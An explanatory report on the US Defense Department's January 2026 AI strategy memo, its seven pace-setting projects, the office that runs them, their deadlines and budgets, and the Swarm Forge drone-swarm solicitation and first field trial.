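# The seven pace-setting projects of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy

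## Background: the January 2026 memo and the office that runs the projects

The pace-setting projects are seven artificial intelligence (AI) projects of the US Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named them in a six-page memo, "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War", which he signed on 9 January 2026 and announced three days later. They range from drone swarms and battle-planning software to a website where office staff can use commercial chatbots. Hegseth wants each project to produce something troops or staff can use, and the seven together to show the rest of the department how to adopt AI faster. President Donald Trump gave the department the secondary title "Department of War" by executive order in September 2025, but only Congress can change its legal name.

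### The announcement

Hegseth presented the strategy on 12 January in a speech at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket-building site in Texas. The Pentagon released the AI memo and two companion memos that evening, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, one companion memo splits the department's main data platform, Advana, into three programmes, including a War Data Platform that will give AI software standard access to the department's data. The other, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), makes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the department's only chief technology officer and groups its innovation offices around him.

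Hegseth justified all this by saying that the United States is in an AI race. In the AI memo, which the Department of War (2026) published without its classified annex, he predicts that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade and says private companies are setting the pace. He argues that the United States has computing power, AI developers, investors and two decades of combat data that no rival can copy. In his view, the obstacles are the department's own procedures for sharing data, approving software and signing contracts. He wants to make the military "AI-first" by redesigning each job as if today's AI had existed when the job was first devised.

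Hegseth was blunter in his speech, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, where he complained that the department had "created endless projects with no accountable owners". Each of the seven projects would therefore have one owner, who would report every month.

Neither the memo nor the speech gives figures for the American lead that Hegseth wants to extend. In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's AI office, gave some in testimony to a House subcommittee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) cites unnamed experts who estimate that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. But it also puts private American spending on AI infrastructure above $400 billion in 2025 alone, so which country is ahead on this measure depends heavily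 on whether private spending is included.

### The seven projects

Hegseth sorted the projects into three mission areas: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise", the department's word for its own administration.

| Project | Mission area | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Combat units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with AI, especially with drone swarms |
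| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better combat simulations, for working out tactics and improving AI systems |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | A faster route from knowledge of foreign weapons to new American ones |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | AI tools for deterring adversaries through changing pressure with results that analysts can interpret |
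| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | A website that gives about three million personnel access to commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A standard method for building AI agents that do office work |

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, drawing on data and tools, with limited supervision. If spare parts run short, an agent might check the stocks, find a supplier and draft an order for an officer to approve, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about the shortage. Enterprise Agents covers clerical tasks like this one. Agent Network covers tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to the memo. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

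Several of the projects have as a partner a combatant command, a military headquarters that runs US operations in one region or function. Indo-Pacific Command, whose region includes China, co-leads Agent Network and Project Grant, Stanley told the subcommittee. Special Operations Command was the partner for the launch of Swarm Forge, according to the timeline in CDAO's *Organization*, a page on the website of Stanley's office.

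The seven projects were at different stages when Hegseth signed the memo. GenAI.mil was already running. The department had opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced in his SpaceX speech that Grok, from Musk's company xAI, would join. At the other extreme, the memo describes Project Grant in one abstract sentence about moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Officials added little at the launch. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, repeats the memo's descriptions of six projects word for word and rewrites only the one for GenAI.mil, to name Gemini and Grok.

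The public list is also deliberately incomplete. Hegseth describes the seven projects as "initial," and the memo refers to further special initiatives in classified annexes.

### The office in charge

Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the job of "enabling" the projects, which in practice means supplying the computing power, data, AI models, policies and skilled people that all seven need. Each project also has a sponsoring organisation elsewhere in the department, so CDAO does not own them outright, although Stanley calls them CDAO's projects.

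The Pentagon has tried several times to settle where AI belongs in its organisation, most recently with CDAO. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) gives the history. In 2018 the department set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO to succeed the center and report directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. DefenseScoop reported that the new office also absorbed a team of software specialists, the chief data officer's staff and the Advana and Maven programmes. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO down a level, placing it under Michael.

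The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that whatever the intent, troops would conclude that AI "isn't a priority". Senior officials had reportedly found earlier that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, lost influence when it reported to the same under secretary. Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the defense secretary.

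CDAO took the opposite view, announcing that the move would speed up the adoption of AI across the department (CDAO, 2025). Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, was still defending it the following year in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). His most concrete example was that CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering software. That is a real but modest saving, and it does not address Shanahan's point about rank. The January memo partly does. It keeps CDAO under Michael but requires the pace-setting projects to show their progress every month to Feinberg as well, which restores their regular access to the deputy secretary.

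Stanley became chief in January 2026, when Hegseth announced his appointment in the SpaceX speech. He was the third person to run the office in under a year. ExecutiveGov reported that Douglas Matty, who took over in April 2025, had left to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme, and that Mapes had filled in. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, but most of his career, as described in CDAO's *Leadership*, has been in defence, including a year running Project Maven in 2021–22.

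Mapes has day-to-day responsibility for the seven projects; CDAO describes his role as overseeing their execution. A former intelligence official and an Army reservist, he was acting principal deputy for part of 2026 before taking the post permanently. The office had a deputy under him for each mission area: Davey Gibian for warfighting, Rob Malpass for intelligence and David Jin, acting, for enterprise. Jin had led the rollout of GenAI.mil. Gibian and Malpass had both worked at Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI-supported command and targeting software.

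On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. It promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a September 2026 executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical advance.

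The office's website redesign had more practical effect. Vincent found that by late November, ten months after Hegseth promised a single accountable leader for every project, the leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, and one anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty.

### Project Maven, the stated model

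Stanley told Congress that the pace-setting projects draw on the characteristics of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a response to a glut of drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching footage for small signs of a threat. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Deputy Secretary Robert Work gave a new team the first task of using AI to take over part of the video analysis in the campaign against the Islamic State. He told the team to deliver in 90-day sprints and update him monthly.

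Its aims were easy to check. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, listed them in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software was meant to recognise 38 classes of objects, reach the field by the end of 2017 and eventually let one analyst do the work of two or three. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". The team started with six people. According to an early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its software was already in use against the Islamic State and was popular with the intelligence staff who worked with it.

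According to Stanley, the way analysts worked was a bigger problem than recognising objects. They were still copying findings into PowerPoint slides and turning between eight unconnected screens, and a better algorithm did not change that. Maven progressed when its engineers sat with the analysts, studied how they worked and built the software around it.

Stanley contrasted this with the "program of record", the Pentagon's ordinary way of buying equipment, in which an approved acquisition programme has formal requirements and its own place in the budget. Officials first settle what the product must do. Design, prototypes, testing and purchase then follow in order, often over many years. This makes sense for fighter jets, since the services need hundreds of near-identical aircraft, with spare parts and trained crews, for decades. Stanley describes such programmes as "built for scale". They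 suit AI software badly because the underlying models change within months, so a product that meets the original requirements may be out of date when it arrives. In a pace-setting project, a small team instead gives users an early version, fixes it in response to their complaints and plans wide distribution afterwards.

The contrast is partly fair, but Maven was never an alternative to programs of record. Work directed the team in his memo to integrate its algorithms into them. Stanley told the same subcommittee that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project and which US forces used for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, is itself becoming a program of record. Maven's fast start postponed the slower work of budgets, training and support until there was a product worth supporting, and the pace-setting projects will presumably have to do that work too.

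The new projects copy Maven's management more closely than its focus. Like Maven, each has a single leader, early users and a monthly report to the deputy secretary. But Maven began with one job that one group already did by hand, so anyone could see whether the software helped. GenAI.mil has users to count, but it is much harder to say what failure would look like for Project Grant or for the "playbook" that Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce.

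### Orders, promises and results

Three questions therefore apply to every project: what Hegseth ordered in the memo; what officials promised later in speeches, testimony and calls for bids; and what anyone has shown to have happened, through a field trial, a signed contract, a count of users or an outside review.

The three answers are easy to confuse because officials often use the same words for all of them. In May 2026 Stanley told Congress that CDAO had "launched seven PSPs" (pace-setting projects). That included GenAI.mil, which he said had more than 1.2 million users, but also Open Arsenal and Project Grant, which he described together in one sentence about breaking down barriers between military and intelligence data. His statement does not mention Enterprise Agents by name.

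Hegseth directed CDAO to design the measures of speed, usage and military effect that the department will use to judge its AI projects. So many of the published results come from the office whose work they describe.

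## What the memo orders: deadlines, reports, powers and money

Hegseth's memo is far more specific about how to run the seven projects than about what they must achieve. Each project gets one sentence, and most of those sentences set a direction without a target. For instance, he asks Swarm Forge to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting, but does not say how many contests it should hold, which units should take part or what would count as a good result. An official could therefore run it badly for a year and still claim to have followed the order.

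Two of the project descriptions come closer to setting a target. The Department of War memo says that Open Arsenal will turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and that GenAI.mil will put leading AI models in the hands of three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. Hegseth does not say what event starts the count of hours for Open Arsenal, or whether it ends with a design, a software update or a weapon that a unit can fire, and those could be years apart. The three million figure for GenAI.mil is the size of the workforce, and it would count everyone given access, including employees who never open the site.

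The defence analyst Vincent Carchidi complains in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* that several of the memo's instructions are so general that individual staff will have to decide what they mean. He also points out that the department was already testing battle-management software, developing autonomous aircraft and moving AI from simulations into real vehicles, so some of the new work may duplicate the old. The vague descriptions make this hard to judge. Until someone defines what Agent Network must deliver, an existing battle-management programme could compete with it, be part of it or be the same work under another name.

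### What every project owes

The firm obligations are the ones all seven projects share. Each project has a single leader and a sponsor, and must demonstrate its progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. Its transition partner, the military unit or command that will use the product, must also carry out a first demonstration within six months of the memo.

The six-month requirement is strict because the users must give the demonstration themselves. A company's own engineers can make almost any prototype work in front of visitors, but a planning staff or a drone unit has to learn the software, connect it to its existing networks and find time to practise. Hegseth sets no standard for passing, however, so a command could meet the deadline with a rehearsed half-hour session on invented data or with a month-long trial during a large exercise.

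He also gave deadlines to the rest of the department. The dates below count from the day he signed.

| Deadline (2026) | Who owes it | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February (30 days) | Every military department, combatant command, defence agency and field activity | A choice of at least three "fast-follow" projects |
| 8 February (30 days) | Every service chief and combatant commander | An AI Integration Lead |
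| 8 February (30 days) | Military departments and other components | Current data catalogues, delivered to CDAO |
| 8 February (30 days) | Under secretary for intelligence and security | Equivalent routes to intelligence data |
| 10 March (60 days) | Every component | A plan for hiring and developing AI staff, which the under secretary for personnel then has 30 days to approve, reject or change |
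| 9 April (90 days) | CDAO | Benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models |
| 8 July (180 days) | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | "Any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services |
| 9 July (six months) | The seven projects and their transition partners | First demonstrations |

Nearly everything due before July is administrative work, such as naming, listing or planning something. That is a reasonable way to begin, since CDAO cannot share data without knowing what exists, but a component could meet all of these deadlines without changing how anybody works.

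Hegseth wants the fast-follow projects to move quickly behind the seven pace-setting projects, using whatever the seven make possible. If Agent Network wins approval to connect an AI model to a classified database, another command should be able to use the same connection at once instead of applying from scratch. This sharing is the main practical reason to have pace-setting projects. The three military departments and eleven combatant commands would each have to name three fast-follow projects, making 42 before the agencies add theirs. CDAO has to track them, rank them by speed and impact, and report on them monthly. But each component chooses its own projects, so the easiest way to comply is to pick three things it is already doing.

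The AI Integration Leads have the broader job of making sure that tactics change along with the software. A senior official on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, must monitor this work and report to Hegseth every quarter. If an exercise does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the department's director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who advises on spending, will review its funding. The threat of a review should make commanders take the requirement seriously, but it also gives them a reason to add AI to exercises where it is of little use.

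The objectivity benchmarks may be the hardest item in the table to produce. Hegseth wants models to give "objectively truthful" answers, free of ideological "tuning", and told CDAO to make this a primary criterion when it buys them. Carchidi objects that a generative model learns from what people have written, and people then judge its answers, so the only available standard is a human one, which companies can approximate but never precisely meet. His objection is much stronger for a question like what a rival government intends to do next than for one with a checkable answer, such as the range of a known missile. A benchmark made up of missile ranges would be easy to score but would measure very little about how a model handles questions of intention.

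### Getting new models approved

Hegseth's most precise technical order requires CDAO to arrange with vendors for their latest AI models to be running in the department within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion in future purchases. He had reason to want faster access. Carchidi recalls that Microsoft took 18 months to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 on its top-secret government cloud.

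The usual obstacle is the authorisation to operate, or ATO, a formal decision that software is secure enough to run on a particular network. Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, puts the normal wait at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. An ATO for the Army's office network does not cover the disconnected equipment that soldiers carry in the field, which needs a separate assessment. A new model could therefore reach Pentagon offices within 30 days but take many months longer to reach a brigade.

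Hegseth's remedy is reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's ATO without repeating the work. Courtney illustrates the difficulty with a related problem, testing. Suppose the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair, and the Navy wants to adapt it for its ships' turbines. The Navy's testers don't have to accept the Air Force's evidence, or even read it, because each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. Courtney proposes a tiered certification that would carry over between services. Without something like it, the 30-day rule sets a deadline for an unchanged process.

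The law firm Holland & Knight expects the rule to lead the department to give more weight to how often a company updates its models. A company that prepares its government version before the public launch could then beat a competitor with a better model but a slower security team. The firm also expects the "any lawful use" language to create tension with AI companies' usual acceptable-use policies.

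### The power to waive rules

Hegseth ordered Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board to deal with whatever holds projects up. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and escalate problems for immediate resolution. The Pentagon writer Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, in his SpaceX speech, described what seems to be the same body as a "barrier removal SWAT team". Hegseth also said the department would now treat obstacles in testing, contracting and data sharing as operational risks.

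"Non-statutory" covers many requirements, since the department writes many of its own rules. Courtney cites a testing manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the data a contractor used for training. Without that requirement, a system could train on the test data, do well on the test, and then fail on anything new. The memo's wording would presumably let the board waive it. Other rules may only duplicate paperwork. Hegseth does not say how the board should tell useful rules from redundant ones, who sits on the board, or whether it must keep a public list of its waivers.

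The board cannot waive an act of Congress, and Congress had just added several relevant requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the department 180 days to write an AI security policy covering threats such as tampering with a model or tricking it with hostile prompts. The act also required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop common standards for assessing AI models. So in the same six months, officials had to get new models into use much faster and design a new process for checking them. Courtney points out that neither Hegseth nor Congress told the services how to do both.

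His main criticism of the board is that it is "reactive", taking up a case after a project is already stuck. A waiver may free one drone team from a rule, but the next team will face the same rule unless someone rewrites it.

CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Disputes over data have a tighter timetable, since an official who refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who must either fix the problem or take it to Feinberg. This moves the burden of argument from the office that wants the data to the office that holds it. Hegseth's explanation in the speech was that data hoarding is "a national security risk". Michael is hardly neutral, though, because CDAO works for him. An intelligence officer who refused for a good reason, such as protecting a source, would have to persuade the requester's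 boss.

Even when the holder agrees, the data may not be usable. Courtney gives the example of a Navy model trained on sonar recordings, which the Army would have to retrain on its own data before using it on land. If Army staff had labelled and stored that data differently, engineers would first have to convert it. The catalogues due in February help engineers find the data, but not convert it.

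### Paying for what people use

Hegseth asked CDAO for two kinds of measurement. The first covers how fast the seven projects put software into use and how long an operational task takes with it. The memo gives no date for these measures, but in the speech three days later he gave Stanley's team 30 days, until 11 February. The second covers how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their mission. This second kind matters more because officials must rely mainly on it when they decide which systems to keep funding and which to retire.

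Usage figures would show within weeks if nobody wanted a piece of software, even if the contractor had met every milestone in its contract. They are also easy to collect and come from the people doing the work, which fits Stanley's account of how Project Maven improved. If staff have an office tool for six months and hardly use it, the department can be fairly confident that it should stop paying for it.

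High use is much weaker evidence. Someone who gets a useless answer from a chatbot and asks four more times generates five times as much activity as someone who gets a good answer the first time. Staff may also open a tool because a commander told them to, or because the department took away the one they preferred. If project leaders know their budgets depend on activity, they have a reason to encourage more of it.

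Totals can also combine very different things. In March Stanley told an industry conference that staff had built about 20,000 AI agents in the two weeks after the department gave them a tool called Agent Builder, according to GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). Some wrote memos or reviewed emails, while at least one combined four sources of data into a dashboard. The figure shows a lot of curiosity about the tool, but not how many agents anybody used more than once or whether their work was correct.

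Ranking the projects by use would hurt the specialised ones most. GenAI.mil is for everyone, and Michael told senators in May that 1.4 million people had used the department's generative AI tools (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026)). Perhaps only a few dozen analysts will ever need what Project Grant produces. A command might run a simulation from Ender's Foundry twice a year and discover that its war plan does not work. That would be worth far more than a tool for editing emails, but the simulation would rank very low by use.

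The mission-impact measure should correct for this, but it is much harder to produce than a count of logins. To find out whether an AI planning tool helps, CDAO would have to give similar problems to staffs with and without it and have experienced officers compare the plans, ideally without knowing which ones were made with the tool. The risk is that the department will fund projects based on the figures it already has while continuing to promise better ones.

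Speed figures have a similar weakness because they improve whether a targeting team finds information sooner or skips a check. Hegseth does not ask for error rates as well, although CDAO could include them under mission impact.

Even excellent measurements would affect only part of the spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in February 2026 that Michael's office has no statutory authority to certify the military departments' budgets. That limits its ability to make them follow department-wide priorities. If CDAO found that an Army AI tool was useless, Michael could complain to Feinberg, but he could not refuse to certify the Army's budget.

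### Where the money comes from

The memo gives no costs. Hegseth says he will use existing AI programmes, the reconciliation law that Congress passed in 2025 (the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) and a Joint Acceleration Reserve. He says only that the reserve involves "expanded budget withhold" flexibility, and does not give its size or rules. A withhold is money that headquarters keeps back from the rest of the department during the year, so the reserve would presumably let senior officials steer some of that money towards AI.

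Congress was already wary of giving the department more freedom over its budget. In January 2026 negotiators on the annual defence spending bill said they supported its plans to buy weapons faster, but they resisted changes to the budget system until the department had fixed its own procedures. They warned against "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems at exorbitant cost", according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). They were discussing weapons in general, but their warning applies equally to AI projects that officials judge by speed.

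The reconciliation law provided far more money, about $152 billion that the department could spend over five years. Officials first planned to spend $113 billion of it in fiscal 2026, then decided to spend all of it that year, according to a plan described in Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation revealed* (2026). They told lawmakers that they would speed up where they could do so "without sacrificing effectiveness", as Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill* (2026) reported. But Congress divided the money among specific purposes, such as $450 million for using autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding, when it passed the law six months before Hegseth named the projects. Any share for the seven projects would have to fit one of those purposes.

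The department's ordinary budget request for 2026 also predates the projects. It included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Two smaller budget lines are closer to CDAO's work. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* describes a $582.6 million request for shared digital tools and prototypes that make AI easier to adopt. HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities Software Pilot Program* describes a $402.8 million request for data, analytics and AI software, most of which CDAO manages.

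The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) does mention the projects, and requests $500 million in "additional resources" for them on the same Alpha-1 line. That is about 0.5 per cent of the $102.5 billion it requests for new technology and autonomy. It does not divide the money among the seven projects. The uses it lists are automation for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance but, oddly, not drone swarms, simulations or campaign planning. This may be because the money is mostly for tools the whole department can share.

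Several other budget lines fund similar work and could easily be added to the projects' budgets by mistake. The table combines figures from that overview and the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

| Fiscal 2027 request | Amount | Connection with the seven projects |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Resources for AI Pace Setting Projects | $500 million | Covers the projects together, with no division between them |
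| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Sounds like Project Grant, but the details are classified and the public text does not link the two |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Pays for command software in the same field as Agent Network, under separate names |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46 billion | Pays for data centres and computing for the whole department |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Pays for drones and defences against them, through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group; does not mention Swarm Forge |

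None of these lines gives the cost of an individual project, so outsiders cannot use them to work out what GenAI.mil costs per user or whether Ender's Foundry gets more money than Open Arsenal. The department presents GenAI.mil as an example of its AI investments without giving a figure.

The $500 million was also far from certain. It belongs to a $350 billion package that the department expects Congress to provide through another reconciliation bill, separately from the annual spending acts. That bill had not passed by mid-June 2026, when Michael said that if it failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap drones, as Smith (2026) reported for ExecutiveGov. That summer, the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had not passed the regular 2027 defence spending act either. Fiscal 2027 began in October, so the demonstrations due in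 July had to run on 2026 funds.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the memo's deadlines are for internal documents. Hegseth does not require anyone to publish the fast-follow lists, data catalogues, hiring plans or monthly reports. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that a component missed a deadline just because they have not seen its list, or that it met one just because nobody complained.

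Officials have described progress in more general terms. At the March conference Stanley said CDAO was trying to get working tools to troops, find out what was blocking delivery and identify what it could expand. He wanted to cut delivery times from two or three years to a few months, partly by releasing software at about 80 per cent of the intended performance. He also said the reorganisation of Advana was under way. The companion memo, as summarised by Holland & Knight, sets a separate timetable for that work, with milestones up to 270 days after signing and a report to the deputy secretary every 45 days.

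At least part of the measurement system meant to guide funding was still a plan in April, three months after Hegseth ordered the measurements. That month, the department wrote in the overview book for its 2027 budget request that it "will deliver resources" for evaluating AI tools in real time and abandoning models that perform badly.

Some of the missing detail, such as targets or budgets for the seven public projects, may be in the memo's classified annex, but the annex may not cover those projects at all. CDAO must speed up and rank the annex's initiatives alongside the fast-follow projects. The memo requires no reports to Congress, so members who want to know whether a project is on time have to ask.

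## Swarm Forge: evidence from solicitations and field trials

Outsiders can follow Swarm Forge more easily than most of the seven projects because CDAO cannot run it without companies. The office has to advertise for proposals, tell bidders what their drones must do, and fly the drones at a named base on named dates. So far, it has published much more about how the contests should work than about what happened at them.

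### How the competition works

Hegseth's memo calls Swarm Forge a "competitive mechanism". CDAO published the rules two months later in *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), a call for proposals dated 16 March.

Companies had until 17 April to submit a five-page white paper and a one-page summary chart. CDAO planned to invite the most promising companies to a Crucible, a quarterly field event where companies and troops would test swarms together and adjust the hardware, software and tactics as they learned. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*, officials intended to choose companies for awards at the 22–26 June Crucible, and said more contracts could follow for combining different makers' drones. They also said they might use AI to help assess the white papers, but people would make the final decisions.

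This work produces a "swarm package" of drones, mission software, logic for dividing tasks among the drones, operator controls and tactics. CDAO wants packages ready for military units within 90 days.

Including the tactics is sensible, because a platoon given only drones and a tablet would have to work out how many drones to launch, how far apart to fly them and what to do if half of them lost contact. CDAO says in the call that the United States lacks both "the inventory and the doctrine" for using cheap robots in large numbers. Doctrine, a military's agreed way of fighting, also covers questions too broad for a package to settle, such as when a commander should send a swarm instead of calling for artillery, and who keeps helicopters out of the swarm's way. DefenseScoop noted that officials had not explained how Swarm Forge would settle such questions.

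Small firms can enter at little expense because the white paper is short. But CDAO limited the field by asking for technology at "TRL 6+", meaning at least a working prototype tested in a realistic setting. It was more flexible about what the technology should do. Companies could propose swarms that stop enemy drones, relay communications or deceive an enemy, and a firm with only one useful part, such as a better radio, could also apply.

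### What the drones have to do

Each entrant had to fly at least four drones at once, and CDAO specified military size groups 1 and 2, which cover drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). Four drones are enough to test whether a system can divide up targets and avoid collisions, but they make a very small swarm for a project meant to provide "massed" robots. A system that passes easily with four drones could fail with a hundred, because the number of pairs that might collide or interfere with one another's radio signals rises from six to 4,950.

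The main task was to "find, fix, finish", meaning to discover a target, pin down its position and strike it. CDAO wanted the swarm to do all of this by itself. It also asked for swarms that work "in a non-deterministic manner", with drones responding to what they meet instead of following a fixed script. That makes them harder for an enemy to predict, but also harder for testers, because one good flight is weak evidence about the next if the same order can produce a different flight each time.

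The most demanding condition was that the drones had to come from more than one company. CDAO wanted "multi-vendor" command, control and autonomy, and ruled out using several models from a single manufacturer.

When one company builds the whole swarm, its engineers choose the radio, autopilot and message formats, and they know how tightly each drone turns and how long its battery lasts. In a mixed swarm, someone has to collect all this information and keep it up to date. Suppose two drones are three kilometres from a target, one flying at 60 km/h and the other at 120 km/h. The slower one needs three minutes to get there and the faster one 90 seconds, so the faster one has to wait 90 seconds for both to strike together. A quadcopter can hover while it waits, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle, which takes up airspace. Software will get the timing wrong if it has no data on which kind of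 drone it is commanding.

The number of translations also grows quickly with the number of companies. If five companies each write a separate translation for every other company's drones, they need twenty, and several may break whenever one company updates its software. With a common standard they need only five, one for each company, but they all have to agree on the standard or buy it from its owner.

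Auterion, a drone software company based in Virginia and Munich, is trying to be that owner. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, that it links different makers' drones through common software and sells electronics that manufacturers can bolt on to run it. The Droning Company's *Auterion Performs World’s First Multi-Manufacturer Swarm Strike* (2025) describes a live demonstration for government customers in which Auterion combined fixed-wing and camera-guided drones from different manufacturers. So a small mixed swarm is possible. But this approach gives the department a choice of drones while making it depend on one supplier for the software that coordinates them, and CDAO asked for several software vendors too.

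The department has a practical reason to insist on mixing makes of drone, because it is buying small drones from many companies at once and a unit may well end up with several makes. Without common control, each make would need its own operators, and a brigade could own thousands of drones but be unable to use two makes together.

According to DefenseScoop, CDAO also wanted decentralised control, so that the swarm survives if an enemy shoots down any one drone. In such a design, each drone stores the plan, sends its choice of target to the others and takes over the tasks of nearby drones that are lost. This works well while the drones can communicate, but if jamming splits the swarm in half, both halves may attack the same tank and leave another untouched. CDAO therefore asked for communications that resist jamming, and for drones that can navigate without GPS. They might compare camera images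 with a stored map, or use motion sensors to estimate how far they have travelled, though small errors in those estimates add up over a long flight.

The swarm also has to recognise targets. Recognition software typically gives each object a score, for instance 80 per cent confidence that it is a tank, and treats it as a target if the score is above a threshold. CDAO wanted operators to be able to adjust the threshold and the types of target during a mission. Lowering the threshold would help the swarm find tanks under camouflage nets, but the swarm would also mistake more tractors for tanks. Operators would be under pressure to lower it when under fire, which is also when mistakes are hardest to check.

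CDAO says the swarm will remain under "meaningful human command", but it also asks for "minimal operator intervention", and its public call does not specify what a person must approve. Human command could mean that an operator approves every strike, or that a commander sets an area, a type of target and a time limit, and the drones then strike without further approval. Only the first would let a person stop the swarm from hitting a particular object, such as a tractor. Stanley told Congress in May that Swarm Forge was "semi-autonomous", which better fits the first reading, while "end-to-end autonomous completion" of a strike mission fits the second. The department's directive on autonomous weapons applies in either case.

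### The January trial at Camp Blanding

Swarm Forge's first public trial took place at Camp Blanding, a National Guard training base in Florida, before any of these rules existed. The published accounts differ on the date, the number of drones and who flew them.

DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that on 8 January a small group of troops launched four first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot normally steers through the drone's camera, towards a column of inflatable tanks. Some of the drones carried plastic explosives. One drone led the other three to their targets, which blew up at almost the same time. An unnamed defence official told DefenseScoop that a single operator had commanded "three different types" of armed FPV drone over a common communication system.

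Auterion (2026), whose software coordinated the drones, describes one operator using three drones to destroy three separate targets. The better supported date for the test is 8 January, which both the Pentagon's video and DefenseScoop's report point to. Janes (2026), citing Auterion, gives 13 January. That is the date at the top of Auterion's press release, but such dates normally mark the announcement, and Auterion does not say which day the drones flew.

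The numbers would also agree if the leading drone was unarmed. Four drones would then have taken off, three of them with explosives, and the official and Auterion would both have counted only the armed ones. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why DefenseScoop wrote that only some of the four carried explosives. Auterion and the official may also have been describing two separate tests, though this is unlikely because both accounts involve the same base, companies and three simultaneous strikes.

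It is less clear who flew them. Auterion's website says that soldiers, sailors, airmen and Marines "observed" the operation, but the copy of its press release in Defense and Munitions says they "conducted" it. The official said that special operations troops, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal specialists took part, but not who did the flying. The president of the U.S. National Drone Association, a private group that organises military drone competitions, said the group had helped to run the event. The operators' identity matters because a company engineer who knows the software well can use it much more easily than a Marine who has just learned it.

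DefenseScoop asked whether the swarm had used AI, and the official did not specify. According to Auterion, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and the final approach. Even if accurate, this account does not show whether the swarm used AI, since ordinary control software can hold a formation, and Auterion does not say whether the drones recognised the tanks themselves or flew to positions the operator had marked.

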